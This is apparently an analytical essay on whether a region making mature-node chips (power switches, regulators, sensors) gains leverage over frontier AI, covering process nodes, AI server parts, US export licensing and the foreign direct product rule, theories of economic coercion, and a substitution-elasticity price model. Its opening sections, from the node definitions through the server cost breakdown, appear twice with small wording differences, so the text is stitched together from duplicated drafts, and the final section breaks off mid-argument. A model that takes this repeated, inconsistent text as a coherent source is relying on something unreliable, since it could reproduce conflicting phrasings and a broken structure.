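# Does Mature-Node Chip Manufacturing Give a Region Leverage over Frontier AI?

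## Chip generations and the parts of an AI server

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. The densest chips hold billions of transistors. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, train and run those models on very large numbers of AI accelerators, which are processors with circuits suited to the arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best known. People in the field call the combined capacity of these processors compute. Only a few factories can make accelerators. Far more make simpler chips for cars, industrial machines, household appliances and the data centres that house the accelerators.

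Governments have come to see chip factories as a source of bargaining power. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), a staff document behind the EU's proposed second Chips Act, describes semiconductors as a possible "source of geopolitical leverage". European chipmakers such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics are strong in small control chips, sensors and power devices, which mostly come from older production lines. They do not make AI accelerators, but AI data centres need the older sort of chip too. Whether this gives a region with older factories any say over who builds frontier AI, and on what terms, depends first on which chips go where, who makes them, and who may forbid their sale.

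### What a process node is

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, meaning a set of production steps and design rules that a factory offers under one label, such as 28 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). The number once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor, usually the length of its gate, the part that turns the current on and off. It no longer does, and a 3 nm chip need not have any feature that measures three nanometres. The Commission now calls the node "primarily a marketing and benchmarking label". A smaller number still means that the transistors sit closer together, so a chip of the same area can do more work, or the same work with less power.

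Most of the difficulty lies in printing finer patterns, a step called lithography. *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the process. A machine projects light through a patterned mask, or reflects light off it, onto a wafer, a silicon disc coated with light-sensitive material. The light hardens or softens the coating. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon beneath them, strips off the remaining coating and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light.

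Dylan assigns the 40 nm to 7 nm nodes to these DUV machines and those at 5 nm and below to EUV, while the Commission counts 7 nm as EUV. The two are compatible because a factory can reach about 7 nm with the older DUV light if it prints a single layer in several passes. The extra passes take time and add chances for error, and errors lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

The Commission and the US Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025) both put mature nodes at 28 nm and above. American subsidy law uses the word "legacy" instead. Under the definition in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, an entry in the US government's online code of regulations, a logic chip (one that processes data) is legacy if it belongs to the 28 nm generation or an older one. DRAM, a computer's working memory, is legacy if its half-pitch, a measure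 of how tightly the lines are spaced, exceeds 18 nm. NAND flash, used for storage, is legacy if it has fewer than 128 layers. Regardless of these thresholds, a chip is not legacy if the rules class it as critical to national security, if its transistors use a newer design than the flat one, such as the fin-shaped FinFET, or if its maker has used advanced three-dimensional packaging.

The leading edge is harder to define. The Commission's glossary defines it as 7 nm and below, but the same document's main text measures Europe's shortfall in foundries "below 10nm". *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*, a commentary on the proposal from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, also uses 10 nm. The US subsidy programme set its line for logic chips at 5 nm and had a separate "current-generation" class between leading-edge and mature-node plants, as the law firm Crowell &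 Moring notes in its account of the application rounds.

Some factories fall between mature and leading edge. ESMC, a joint venture led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, is building a plant in Dresden that will start with 28/22 nm processes and later add 16/12 nm. By the Commission's definitions, the first part of that range only just counts as mature, and the rest is neither mature nor leading edge. The Commission's two cutoffs still work well for questions about AI, because accelerators are clearly below 7 nm and most of the power and control chips around them are clearly above 28 nm.

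Who can use a chip factory depends on its owner's business model as well as its node. A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs; TSMC is the largest. A foundry's typical customer is a fabless company, such as Nvidia, which designs and sells chips but owns no wafer plant. An integrated device manufacturer designs, makes and sells its own chips. Intel has long worked this way. The Commission estimates that Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland can start about 35,000 wafers a month on Intel 3, a 3 nm-class process, but Intel uses that capacity for its own products. The Commission therefore reports that the EU has a leading-edge plant but no leading-edge foundry capacity. In 2023, Taiwan held 77 per cent of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below, and South Korea held the other 23 per cent.

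### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's B200, an accelerator of the company's Blackwell generation, passes through roughly eight steps on its way to use.

1. Design: Nvidia, in the United States.
2. Design software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, with Siemens EDA of Germany a smaller third.
3. Manufacturing tools: ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines, alongside American suppliers of other equipment such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.
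4. Wafer fabrication, also called the front end: TSMC, in Taiwan.
5. Memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.
6. Packaging: TSMC again, which joins the processor to its memory on an interposer, a layer of wiring with small bridges of mature-node silicon set into it.
7. Server assembly: Foxconn of Taiwan, and Supermicro and Dell of the United States.
8. Data centre: mostly American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

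Design software comes in suites that cover everything from checking a circuit's logic to signing off the final layout, so it is hard to switch suppliers. By the Commission's figures, the three firms in that line held over 75 per cent of the world market in 2024 and around 80 per cent after Synopsys bought the simulation company Ansys in 2025. The most important memory for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Steps 4 and 6 need different skills. The front end turns a blank wafer into a wafer full of circuits, and the back end cuts up the wafer, then packages and tests the chips.

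A company based in one country can depend on technology and factories in others. Much of what Siemens EDA sells comes from Mentor Graphics, an American firm that Siemens acquired, so the US government could restrict its sale. ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego and the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, according to Dylan. A European maker of older chips may produce its wafers in Europe and then send them to Asia for assembly and testing, since China and Taiwan have 58 per cent of the world's contract sites for this work, and none of the twenty largest firms in that business has its headquarters in the EU.

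Few firms can enter leading-edge chipmaking. The Commission estimates that a leading-edge factory costs 20 to 30 billion dollars, and it must run near full capacity to recover that cost. Much of the knowledge needed to run one is held by engineers or kept as trade secrets, and customers are reluctant to leave a supplier that already makes their chips well. Mature nodes are cheaper to enter, and many more companies and countries make chips at them.

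### Inside an AI server

The analysis firm TechInsights takes electronic products apart and prices the pieces. Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2025) gives its account of a Supermicro server with eight B200 accelerators, two Intel Xeon processors and 24 memory modules, priced at $224,878.50. The accelerators make up about $120,000 of the $150,500 total for the ten major components, or 80 per cent. The two Intel processors add about $17,600, 23 of the memory modules about $8,800, and five of the power supplies $1,120.

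The small chips around these come from different makers, only some of them European. The main board has power switches from Infineon and a regulator from STMicroelectronics, both European firms. It also has voltage converters from Monolithic Power Systems, a current monitor from Analog Devices and several parts from Texas Instruments, all American firms. The memory board has a temperature sensor from Renesas, a Japanese firm, and the storage board has small memory chips from GigaDevice and Giantec, both Chinese.

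A chip company's name is not enough to identify a chip's process node, or even the factory that made it. The firm that designs a chip often does not fabricate it, and usually nothing visible on the chip identifies the fabricator. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products. According to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 44 per cent could not determine whether those products contained chips from Chinese foundries. One company explained that its records might not include the process node.

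A chip's function is a better guide. According to the Commission, AI accelerators are made on advanced nodes, while power management chips and microcontrollers (small self-contained control computers) are made mostly on mature ones. The server's other parts divide roughly as follows.

| Part | Job | Usual process |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Runs the model | Leading edge |
| Host processor (CPU) | Runs the operating system and feeds the accelerators | Leading edge |
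| HBM and DRAM | Hold the data in use | Advanced memory processes, which have their own scale |
| Network switch and adapter chips | Move data between accelerators and between servers | Mostly advanced |
| Optical transceivers | Turn electrical signals into light and back | Mixed: an advanced signal processor, with mostly mature drivers, amplifiers and optical chips |
| Voltage regulators and power switches | Lower the voltage and control the current | Mature |
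| Management controller | Watches the hardware and lets staff restart it from afar | Mostly mature |
| Sensors, clock drivers, small memory chips | Housekeeping | Mostly mature |

Network equipment contains both advanced and mature chips, though it is often listed with the mature parts. The large switch chips are demanding processors, and the mature parts are mostly the small components around them.

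Power chips stay on old processes because a power switch has to withstand tens of volts and carry a heavy current, which would immediately destroy the tiny transistors of a 3 nm chip. The Infineon switches in the Supermicro server are rated at 30 and 80 volts. An accelerator runs at around one volt and draws a very large current, so every AI server needs a chain of conversions. Nvidia's larger product, the GB200 NVL72, is a whole rack in which 72 GPUs work as one system. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* describes how the rack's power supply converts alternating current from the building to direct current and feeds it to a copper bar at the back. Regulators on the trays then lower the voltage in stages to what each processor needs. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and all of it passes through power switches, some made of silicon and some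 of newer materials such as gallium nitride, for which the node number means little.

These parts cost very little compared with the accelerators. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPUs Push Power Semi Content To $191,000* reports Morgan Stanley estimates that the power chips in a Blackwell rack cost between about $11,000 and $18,000, depending on the version. An NVL72 rack costs about $3 million, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000*, so the power chips make up roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of the price. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley puts the thermal components of one Blackwell rack at $49,860, nearly three times the highest Blackwell figure for power chips.

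The share is rough. It compares a bank's estimate of component cost with a selling price that includes Nvidia's large margin, so the share of manufacturing cost would be higher. It also leaves out management controllers, sensors and optical parts, which are hard to add up because they are scattered through the machine. For example, SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 Component BoM and Power Budget Model*, a parts breakdown of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack, lists voltage regulators with the network switches as well as under power delivery. The figure is also rising. Morgan Stanley expects a Rubin rack to contain over $33,000 of power chips, a type that was already in short supply in 2026.

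Chip counts give a different impression from dollar values. The German Marshall Fund writes that data-centre servers need thousands of chips, including both advanced and mature ones. The average car in the BIS survey contained over 1,700. I would not put much weight on either measure alone, because a rack missing one type of regulator does not start, however cheap that regulator is.

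## Chip generations and the parts of an AI server

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. The densest chips hold billions of transistors. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current models, train and run those models on very large numbers of AI accelerators, which are processors whose circuits suit the arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best known. The combined capacity of these processors is called compute. Only a handful of factories can make accelerators, while far more make simpler chips for cars, industrial machines, household appliances and the data centres in which the accelerators run.

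Governments have come to see chip factories as bargaining power. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), a staff document behind the EU's proposed second Chips Act, describes semiconductors as a possible "source of geopolitical leverage". European chipmakers such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics are strong in small control chips, sensors and power devices, which mostly come from older production lines, but they do not make AI accelerators. AI data centres need the older sort of chip too, so a region with older factories might have some say over who builds frontier AI and on what terms. Whether it does depends first on which chips go where, who makes them, and who may forbid their sale.

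### What a process node is

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, meaning a set of production steps and design rules that a factory offers under one label, such as 28 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). The number once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor, usually the length of its gate (the part that turns the current on and off), but it no longer does. The Commission now calls the node "primarily a marketing and benchmarking label", and a 3 nm chip need not have any feature that measures 3 nm. A smaller number still means that the transistors sit closer together, so a chip of the same area can do more work, or the same work on less power.

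Most of the difficulty lies in printing finer patterns, a step called lithography. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how it works. A machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects light off it, onto a wafer, a silicon disc coated with light-sensitive material. The light hardens or softens the coating. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon beneath them, strips off the remaining coating and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light.

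Dylan assigns the 40 nm to 7 nm nodes to these DUV machines and everything from 5 nm down to EUV, while the Commission counts 7 nm as an EUV node. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a factory can reach about 7 nm with DUV if it prints a single layer in several passes. The extra passes take time, and the added chances for error lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

The Commission counts nodes of 28 nm and above as mature, as does the US industry body in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025). American subsidy law uses the word "legacy" instead. Under the definition in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, an entry in the US government's online code of regulations, a logic chip (one that processes data) is legacy if it belongs to the 28 nm generation or older. DRAM, a computer's working memory, is legacy if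 its half-pitch, a measure of how closely its lines are spaced, exceeds 18 nm. NAND flash, which stores files, is legacy if it has fewer than 128 layers. Even if it meets these criteria, a chip is not legacy if the rules class it as critical to national security, if its transistors have moved beyond the old flat design (as in the fin-shaped transistors called FinFETs), or if its maker used advanced three-dimensional packaging.

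The leading edge is harder to define. The Commission's glossary defines it as 7 nm and below, but the body of the same document measures Europe's shortfall in foundries "below 10nm". The German Marshall Fund's commentary on the proposal, *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*, also uses 10 nm. The US subsidy programme set its threshold for logic chips at 5 nm and had a separate "current-generation" class between leading-edge and mature-node plants, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the application rounds.

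Some factories fall between the Commission's thresholds for mature and leading-edge chips. ESMC, a joint venture of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, is building a plant in Dresden that will start with 28/22 nm processes and move on to 16/12 nm. By the Commission's definitions, only the 28 nm end of that range is mature, and none of it is leading edge. The thresholds still work well for questions about AI, because accelerators are clearly leading edge and most of the power and control chips around them are clearly mature.

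Who can use a chip factory depends on its owner's business model as well as its node. A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs; TSMC is the largest. Its typical customer is a fabless company, such as Nvidia, which designs and sells chips but owns no wafer plant. An integrated device manufacturer designs, makes and sells its own chips, as Intel has long done. The Commission estimates that Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland can start about 35,000 wafers a month on Intel 3, a 3 nm-class process, but Intel uses that capacity for its own products. The Commission therefore reports that the EU has a leading-edge plant but no leading-edge foundry capacity. Taiwan held 77 per cent of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below in 2023, and South Korea held the other 23 per cent.

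### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's B200, an accelerator of the company's Blackwell generation, passes through roughly eight steps on its way to use.

1. Design: Nvidia, in the United States.
2. Design software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA of Germany.
3. Manufacturing tools: ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines, alongside American suppliers of other equipment such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.
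4. Wafer fabrication, also called the front end: TSMC, in Taiwan.
5. Memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.
6. Packaging: TSMC again, which joins the processor to its memory on an interposer, a layer of wiring with small bridges of mature-node silicon set into it.
7. Server assembly: Foxconn of Taiwan, and Supermicro and Dell of the United States.
8. Data centre: mostly American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

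Chip design software comes in suites that cover the whole job, from checking a circuit's logic to signing off the final layout, which makes it hard to switch suppliers. By the Commission's figures, the three leading firms held over 75 per cent of the world market in 2024 and around 80 per cent after Synopsys bought the simulation company Ansys in 2025. The most important memory for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Wafer fabrication, or the front end, builds circuits on a blank wafer. The back end cuts up the wafer, then packages and tests the individual chips, which takes different skills.

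Companies identified with one country can depend on technology, parts or factories in others. Much of what Siemens EDA sells derives from Mentor Graphics, an American firm that Siemens acquired, so US export controls could apply to those products. According to Dylan, ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, and the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. A European company that makes older chips may produce the wafers in Europe and then send them to Asia for assembly and testing, since China and Taiwan have 58 per cent of the world's contract sites for this work, and none of the twenty largest contract assembly and test firms has its headquarters in the EU.

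Few firms can enter leading-edge chipmaking. The Commission estimates that a leading-edge factory can cost 20 to 30 billion dollars, and the factory must run nearly full to pay for itself. Much of the know-how is held by engineers or kept as trade secrets, and customers are reluctant to leave a supplier that already makes their chips well.

### Inside an AI server

The analysis firm TechInsights takes electronic products apart and prices the pieces. Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2025) describes its analysis of a Supermicro server priced at $224,878.50, with eight B200 accelerators, two Intel Xeon processors and 24 memory modules. The accelerators account for about $120,000 of the $150,500 total for the ten major components, or 80 per cent. The two Intel processors account for about $17,600, 23 of the memory modules for about $8,800, and five of the power supplies for $1,120.

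The small chips around these come from different makers, in Europe, the United States, Japan and China. The main board has power switches from Infineon and a regulator from STMicroelectronics, both European firms. It also has voltage converters from Monolithic Power Systems, a current monitor from Analog Devices and several parts from Texas Instruments, all American firms. The memory board has a temperature sensor from Renesas of Japan, and the storage board has small memory chips from GigaDevice and Giantec, both Chinese.

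A maker's name does not identify a chip's process node, or even the factory that made it. The firm that designs a chip often does not fabricate it, and frequently nothing visible on the chip identifies the fabricator. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products. According to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 44 per cent could not determine whether those products contained chips from Chinese foundries. One company explained that its records might not include the process node.

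A chip's function is a better guide. The Commission places AI accelerators on advanced nodes, and power management chips and microcontrollers (small self-contained control computers) mostly on mature ones. The rest of the server divides roughly as follows.

| Part | Job | Usual process |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Runs the model | Leading edge |
| Host processor (CPU) | Runs the operating system and feeds the accelerators | Leading edge |
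| HBM and DRAM | Hold the data in use | Advanced memory processes, which have their own scale |
| Network switch and adapter chips | Move data between accelerators and between servers | Mostly advanced |
| Optical transceivers | Turn electrical signals into light and back | Mixed: an advanced signal processor, with mostly mature drivers, amplifiers and optical chips |
| Voltage regulators and power switches | Lower the voltage and control the current | Mature |
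| Management controller | Watches the hardware and lets staff restart it from afar | Mostly mature |
| Sensors, clock drivers, small memory chips | Housekeeping | Mostly mature |

Network equipment contains both advanced and mature chips, though it is often listed with the mature parts. The large switch chips are demanding processors, and the mature parts are mostly the small components around them.

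Power chips stay on old processes because a power switch has to withstand tens of volts and carry a heavy current, and the tiny transistors of a 3 nm chip would fail at once under that load. The Infineon switches in the Supermicro server are rated for 30 and 80 volts. An accelerator runs at around one volt and draws an enormous current, so every AI server needs a chain of voltage conversions. Nvidia's larger product, the GB200 NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one system. Its power supply converts the building's alternating current to direct current and feeds it to a copper bar at the back, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* describes. Regulators on the trays then lower the voltage in stages to what each processor needs. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and nearly all of it passes through power switches. Some of these are silicon,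 and others are made of newer materials such as gallium nitride, for which the node number means little.

These parts cost very little compared with the accelerators. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPUs Push Power Semi Content To $191,000* reports Morgan Stanley estimates that the power chips in a Blackwell rack cost between about $11,000 and $18,000, depending on the version. An NVL72 rack costs about $3 million, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000*, so the power chips account for roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of the price. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley puts the thermal components of one Blackwell rack at $49,860, nearly three times the highest Blackwell estimate for power chips.

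This share is rough. It compares a bank's estimate of component cost with a selling price that includes Nvidia's large margin, so the share of manufacturing cost would be higher. It also leaves out management controllers, sensors and optical parts, which are hard to add up because they are scattered through the machine. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 Component BoM and Power Budget Model*, a parts breakdown of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack, lists even voltage regulators with the network switches as well as under power delivery. The figure is also rising. Morgan Stanley expects a Rubin rack to contain over $33,000 of power chips, which are already in short supply.

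Counting chips gives a different impression from counting dollars. The German Marshall Fund writes that data-centre servers need thousands of chips, including both advanced and mature ones. The average car in the BIS survey contained over 1,700 chips. Neither measure shows how much a part matters, since a rack missing one type of regulator does not start, however cheap the regulator is.

### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

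Governments normally use export licences to keep chips or machines from particular foreign buyers. Officials publish a list of controlled goods and the destinations, uses or buyers that concern them. A company whose sale matches must apply for a licence, which officials can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. BIS does this in the United States. A product can be "subject to" the American regulations without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

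Export "bans" reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements combined with a policy of refusing applications. Officials review the applications with a "presumption of denial", according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This leaves officials a lot of discretion. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had cut down to suit earlier controls, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

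US export rules cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), they can also cover a foreign-made item with no American parts if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule has several versions, and each applies only if the item also meets a test based on its destination or recipient.

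CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make all their chips, so the rule lets Washington restrict their sales of HBM to China even though both companies are South Korean. BIS had applied the rule in 2020 to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, by requiring a licence for any firm to make chips for Huawei using American technology, software or equipment. In 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking machines. Dylan argues that the US dominates chip design and is present in most other segments, so there is always some American link to invoke. If that is right, the government of the country where a factory is located is seldom the only one with a say over where its chips go.

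## What counts as leverage over frontier AI

Leverage is the ability to change another actor's decision by credibly threatening to withhold something. Damage alone is not leverage, since a fire in a Dresden chip plant could delay a shipment of servers without changing any decision in Washington or San Francisco. A threat also fails if the other side doubts that the government making it would carry it out, as it will when that government has the most to lose.

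Writers on economic coercion define leverage in slightly different ways. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines economic power as the capacity to harm another country more than oneself by withdrawing from trade with it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes an actor that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Dylan sets a stricter test, that leading powers must alter or narrow their choices because a smaller state might cut them off. This test suits a question about AI governance, because a government that could hurt Nvidia but never got anything in return would have had no influence on frontier AI.

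### What people mistake for leverage

A part can be essential to AI servers without giving its maker much leverage. A server won't start without its voltage regulators, but several companies make them, so the force of one maker's threat to withhold them depends on how quickly the others could make up the shortfall.

Market share can also overstate leverage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download, and a company that has downloaded it can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. China could therefore withhold little except future versions.

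Pricing power is the ability to charge more without losing the customer. Dylan thinks ASML has room for much higher margins. These would bring money to the Netherlands, but would not in themselves change what American AI companies or the US government do.

Security of supply means being able to obtain the chips or materials one needs in a crisis. Akimitsu recommends that governments stockpile tungsten, a metal used in chips, because supply outside China would take years to build. A stockpile weakens other countries' threats to cut off tungsten, but it gives the country that holds it no new threat to make. It could still help a government hold out in a dispute that it had started over something else.

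### What a government could want

A government with leverage over frontier AI could use it for at least four purposes: to slow development, to attach conditions to it, to observe who has compute, or to secure its own access. Some of these require much larger concessions from the other side than others. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a target that gives in only if complying would hurt it less than losing access to what the coercing power supplies, so the size of the threat limits how much that power can demand.

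Slowing development is the hardest concession to win from an AI company. The company would have to give up its competitive position, on which it has staked its business, so only the prospect of losing something close to indispensable would persuade it. A government could also stop deliveries without bargaining. It would then need to reduce the number of accelerators in use worldwide, and keep the number down long enough to slow development, while every buyer looked for another source.

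Conditions are easier for the target to accept. A government might ask for safety tests before release, or for data centres on its own territory. Washington attached a condition to chips when it demanded a share of Nvidia's H20 sales to China, and this worked because Nvidia both wanted the licence and had to make the payment. A government that licenses power switches deals with a component maker or a server assembler, but the decisions it wants to influence are made by an AI company or the US government, two or three steps further along the supply chain. Each company along the way will try to avoid the condition by buying elsewhere.

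Observing who has compute may not require any threat. Akimitsu cites an argument by Sastry and colleagues (2024) that compute is unusually governable because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. Companies that sell, package or house accelerators are best placed to count them. A firm that sells sensors by the million, often through distributors, may never learn which ones ended up in an AI cluster.

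Securing access to frontier models became a practical concern for other countries in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning or contractual remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states cannot build frontier models of their own, and they recommend negotiated guarantees of access among other measures. The United States would lose little by granting a guarantee compared with a slowdown of its AI industry, so a modest counter-threat might be enough to get one.

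### Dependence, hubs and chokepoints

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of trade as a source of power. Imports can supply what a country needs for a war, which is security of supply. Trade can also make a partner so reliant on it that the partner will concede something to keep it going, which is leverage. This power comes from asymmetry, because even when a large and a small country exchange goods of equal value, the trade is a far larger share of the small country's economy, and the small country usually has fewer alternative trading partners. Hirschman therefore thought that elementary prudence required small trading countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with one great power.

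In *Beyond asymmetry* (online 2009), critical notes on this early work, Hirschman added that dependence can prompt efforts to end it, because a dominated country has more reason to think about escape than the dominant one has to think about preventing it. A region that tried to use chips as leverage could provoke the same response, since the buyers it would threaten are among the richest companies in the world and could spend heavily on finding another supplier.

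Hirschman judged a country's dependence on a trading partner by how well it could find substitutes if the trade stopped. According to Bhattathiripad and Veetil, he and most later writers used observed trade flows as a proxy and never computed the substitution. Their own model covers 80 economies with 50 industries each. It cuts the trade between one pair of countries at a time, lets buyers and sellers turn to their remaining partners, and compares the losses as a share of each economy. In the median of the 3,160 pairs, one side loses more than four times as large a share as the other, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States loses the smaller share in a rupture with any of its 79 partners, mostly because the same lost dollars are a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a rupture with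 the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less.

Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang find China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has less than its size would predict. This differs in emphasis from the other finding, but both can be true, since a country can have more influence than each of its partners and still have less than its size would predict.

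Bhattathiripad and Veetil consider a cutoff of all trade between two countries at once. A government that relies on chips for leverage is betting that one input can outweigh the general effect of the countries' relative size, but that effect returns if the dispute spreads to other goods.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moves the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Companies looking for efficiency route payments, data and goods through a few hubs, and a hub tends to become cheaper to use, better informed and harder to leave as it grows. A state with legal authority over a hub can limit or punish other people's use of it (the chokepoint effect). It can also collect the information that passes through (the panopticon effect, named after Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards can watch everyone).

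Hosting a network's hub does not by itself let a state gather information through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). The state also needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that runs a messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could make SWIFT both hand over information and cut off other countries. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to provide information but had no institutions for demanding that they shut other states out.

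Farrell and Newman argue against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop several hubs and dependence to become less lopsided over time. But they say their theory is unlikely to fit goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure. Much of the dispute about mature nodes is over whether a 30-volt power switch is such a commodity, or whether the few factories that make a particular version of it behave more like a hub.

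Dylan turns these ideas into conditions for middle powers, meaning states such as the Netherlands or the United Kingdom that have advanced industries but do not lead in AI. The conditions come from a study of US-Dutch negotiations over lithography exports, for which Dylan interviewed former officials from both countries.

1. The middle power controls a chokepoint asset that leading powers cannot easily substitute. Dylan looks for few alternatives, high barriers to entry and no easy way to innovate around the asset.
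2. Losing the asset costs the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, at least for a relevant period. Vertical escalation means harsher measures in the same field, such as a wider use of the foreign direct product rule. Horizontal escalation means retaliation in another field, such as finance or defence.

The comparison of costs is hard to apply because Dylan does not specify the unit. A billion dollars is a much larger share of the Dutch economy than of the American one, so a threat can look strong when losses are measured in dollars but weak when they are measured as a share of the economy. A government might also accept the larger loss if it cared more about the outcome, for example because it feared losing frontier AI altogether. The condition is a good test of whether a threat is believable, but a determined government could fail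 it and still be taken seriously.

### The cost of losing a supplier

Economists have a compact way to work out how much it hurts to lose a supplier. Suppose a buyer needs some input and can get versions of it from several suppliers, each a close but imperfect replacement for the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily the buyer switches. With σ = 5, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's price relative to the rest cuts relative purchases from that supplier by about 5 per cent. If σ stays constant, the buyer's overall price for a usable unit of the input is

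P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where pₖ is the price of supplier k and aₖ is a weight for how well that supplier's version suits the buyer. The share of the buyer's spending that goes to supplier m is

ω = aₘ pₘ^(1−σ) / P^(1−σ).

Now m refuses to sell, which has the same effect as an infinite price. When σ is above 1, the term pₘ^(1−σ) then falls to zero, and the sum inside the brackets loses a fraction ω of its value. If the other suppliers keep their prices, the new overall price satisfies P′^(1−σ) = (1−ω) P^(1−σ), and therefore

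P′ / P = (1−ω)^(−1/(σ−1)).

The table gives the factor by which the input's price rises.

| Share of the lost supplier (ω) | Easy to replace (σ = 5) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 10,000 |

With ω = 0.1 and σ = 5, the price rises by about 2.7 per cent. With ω = 0.9 and σ = 1.5, it rises a hundredfold. Changing only the share or only the elasticity from the first case to the second gives a much smaller rise. As σ falls towards 1, the price increase goes to infinity for any share, because the buyer then cannot do without even a minor supplier.

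The effect on a server's price depends on the input's share of the server's cost. Akimitsu states the standard rule: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. Suppose an input is 2 per cent of a server's cost, which is several times the share of power chips in the price of a Blackwell rack. Losing the easily replaced 10 per cent supplier then adds about 0.05 per cent to the cost, or $1,600 on a $3 million rack, which is too little for any company to change its plans.

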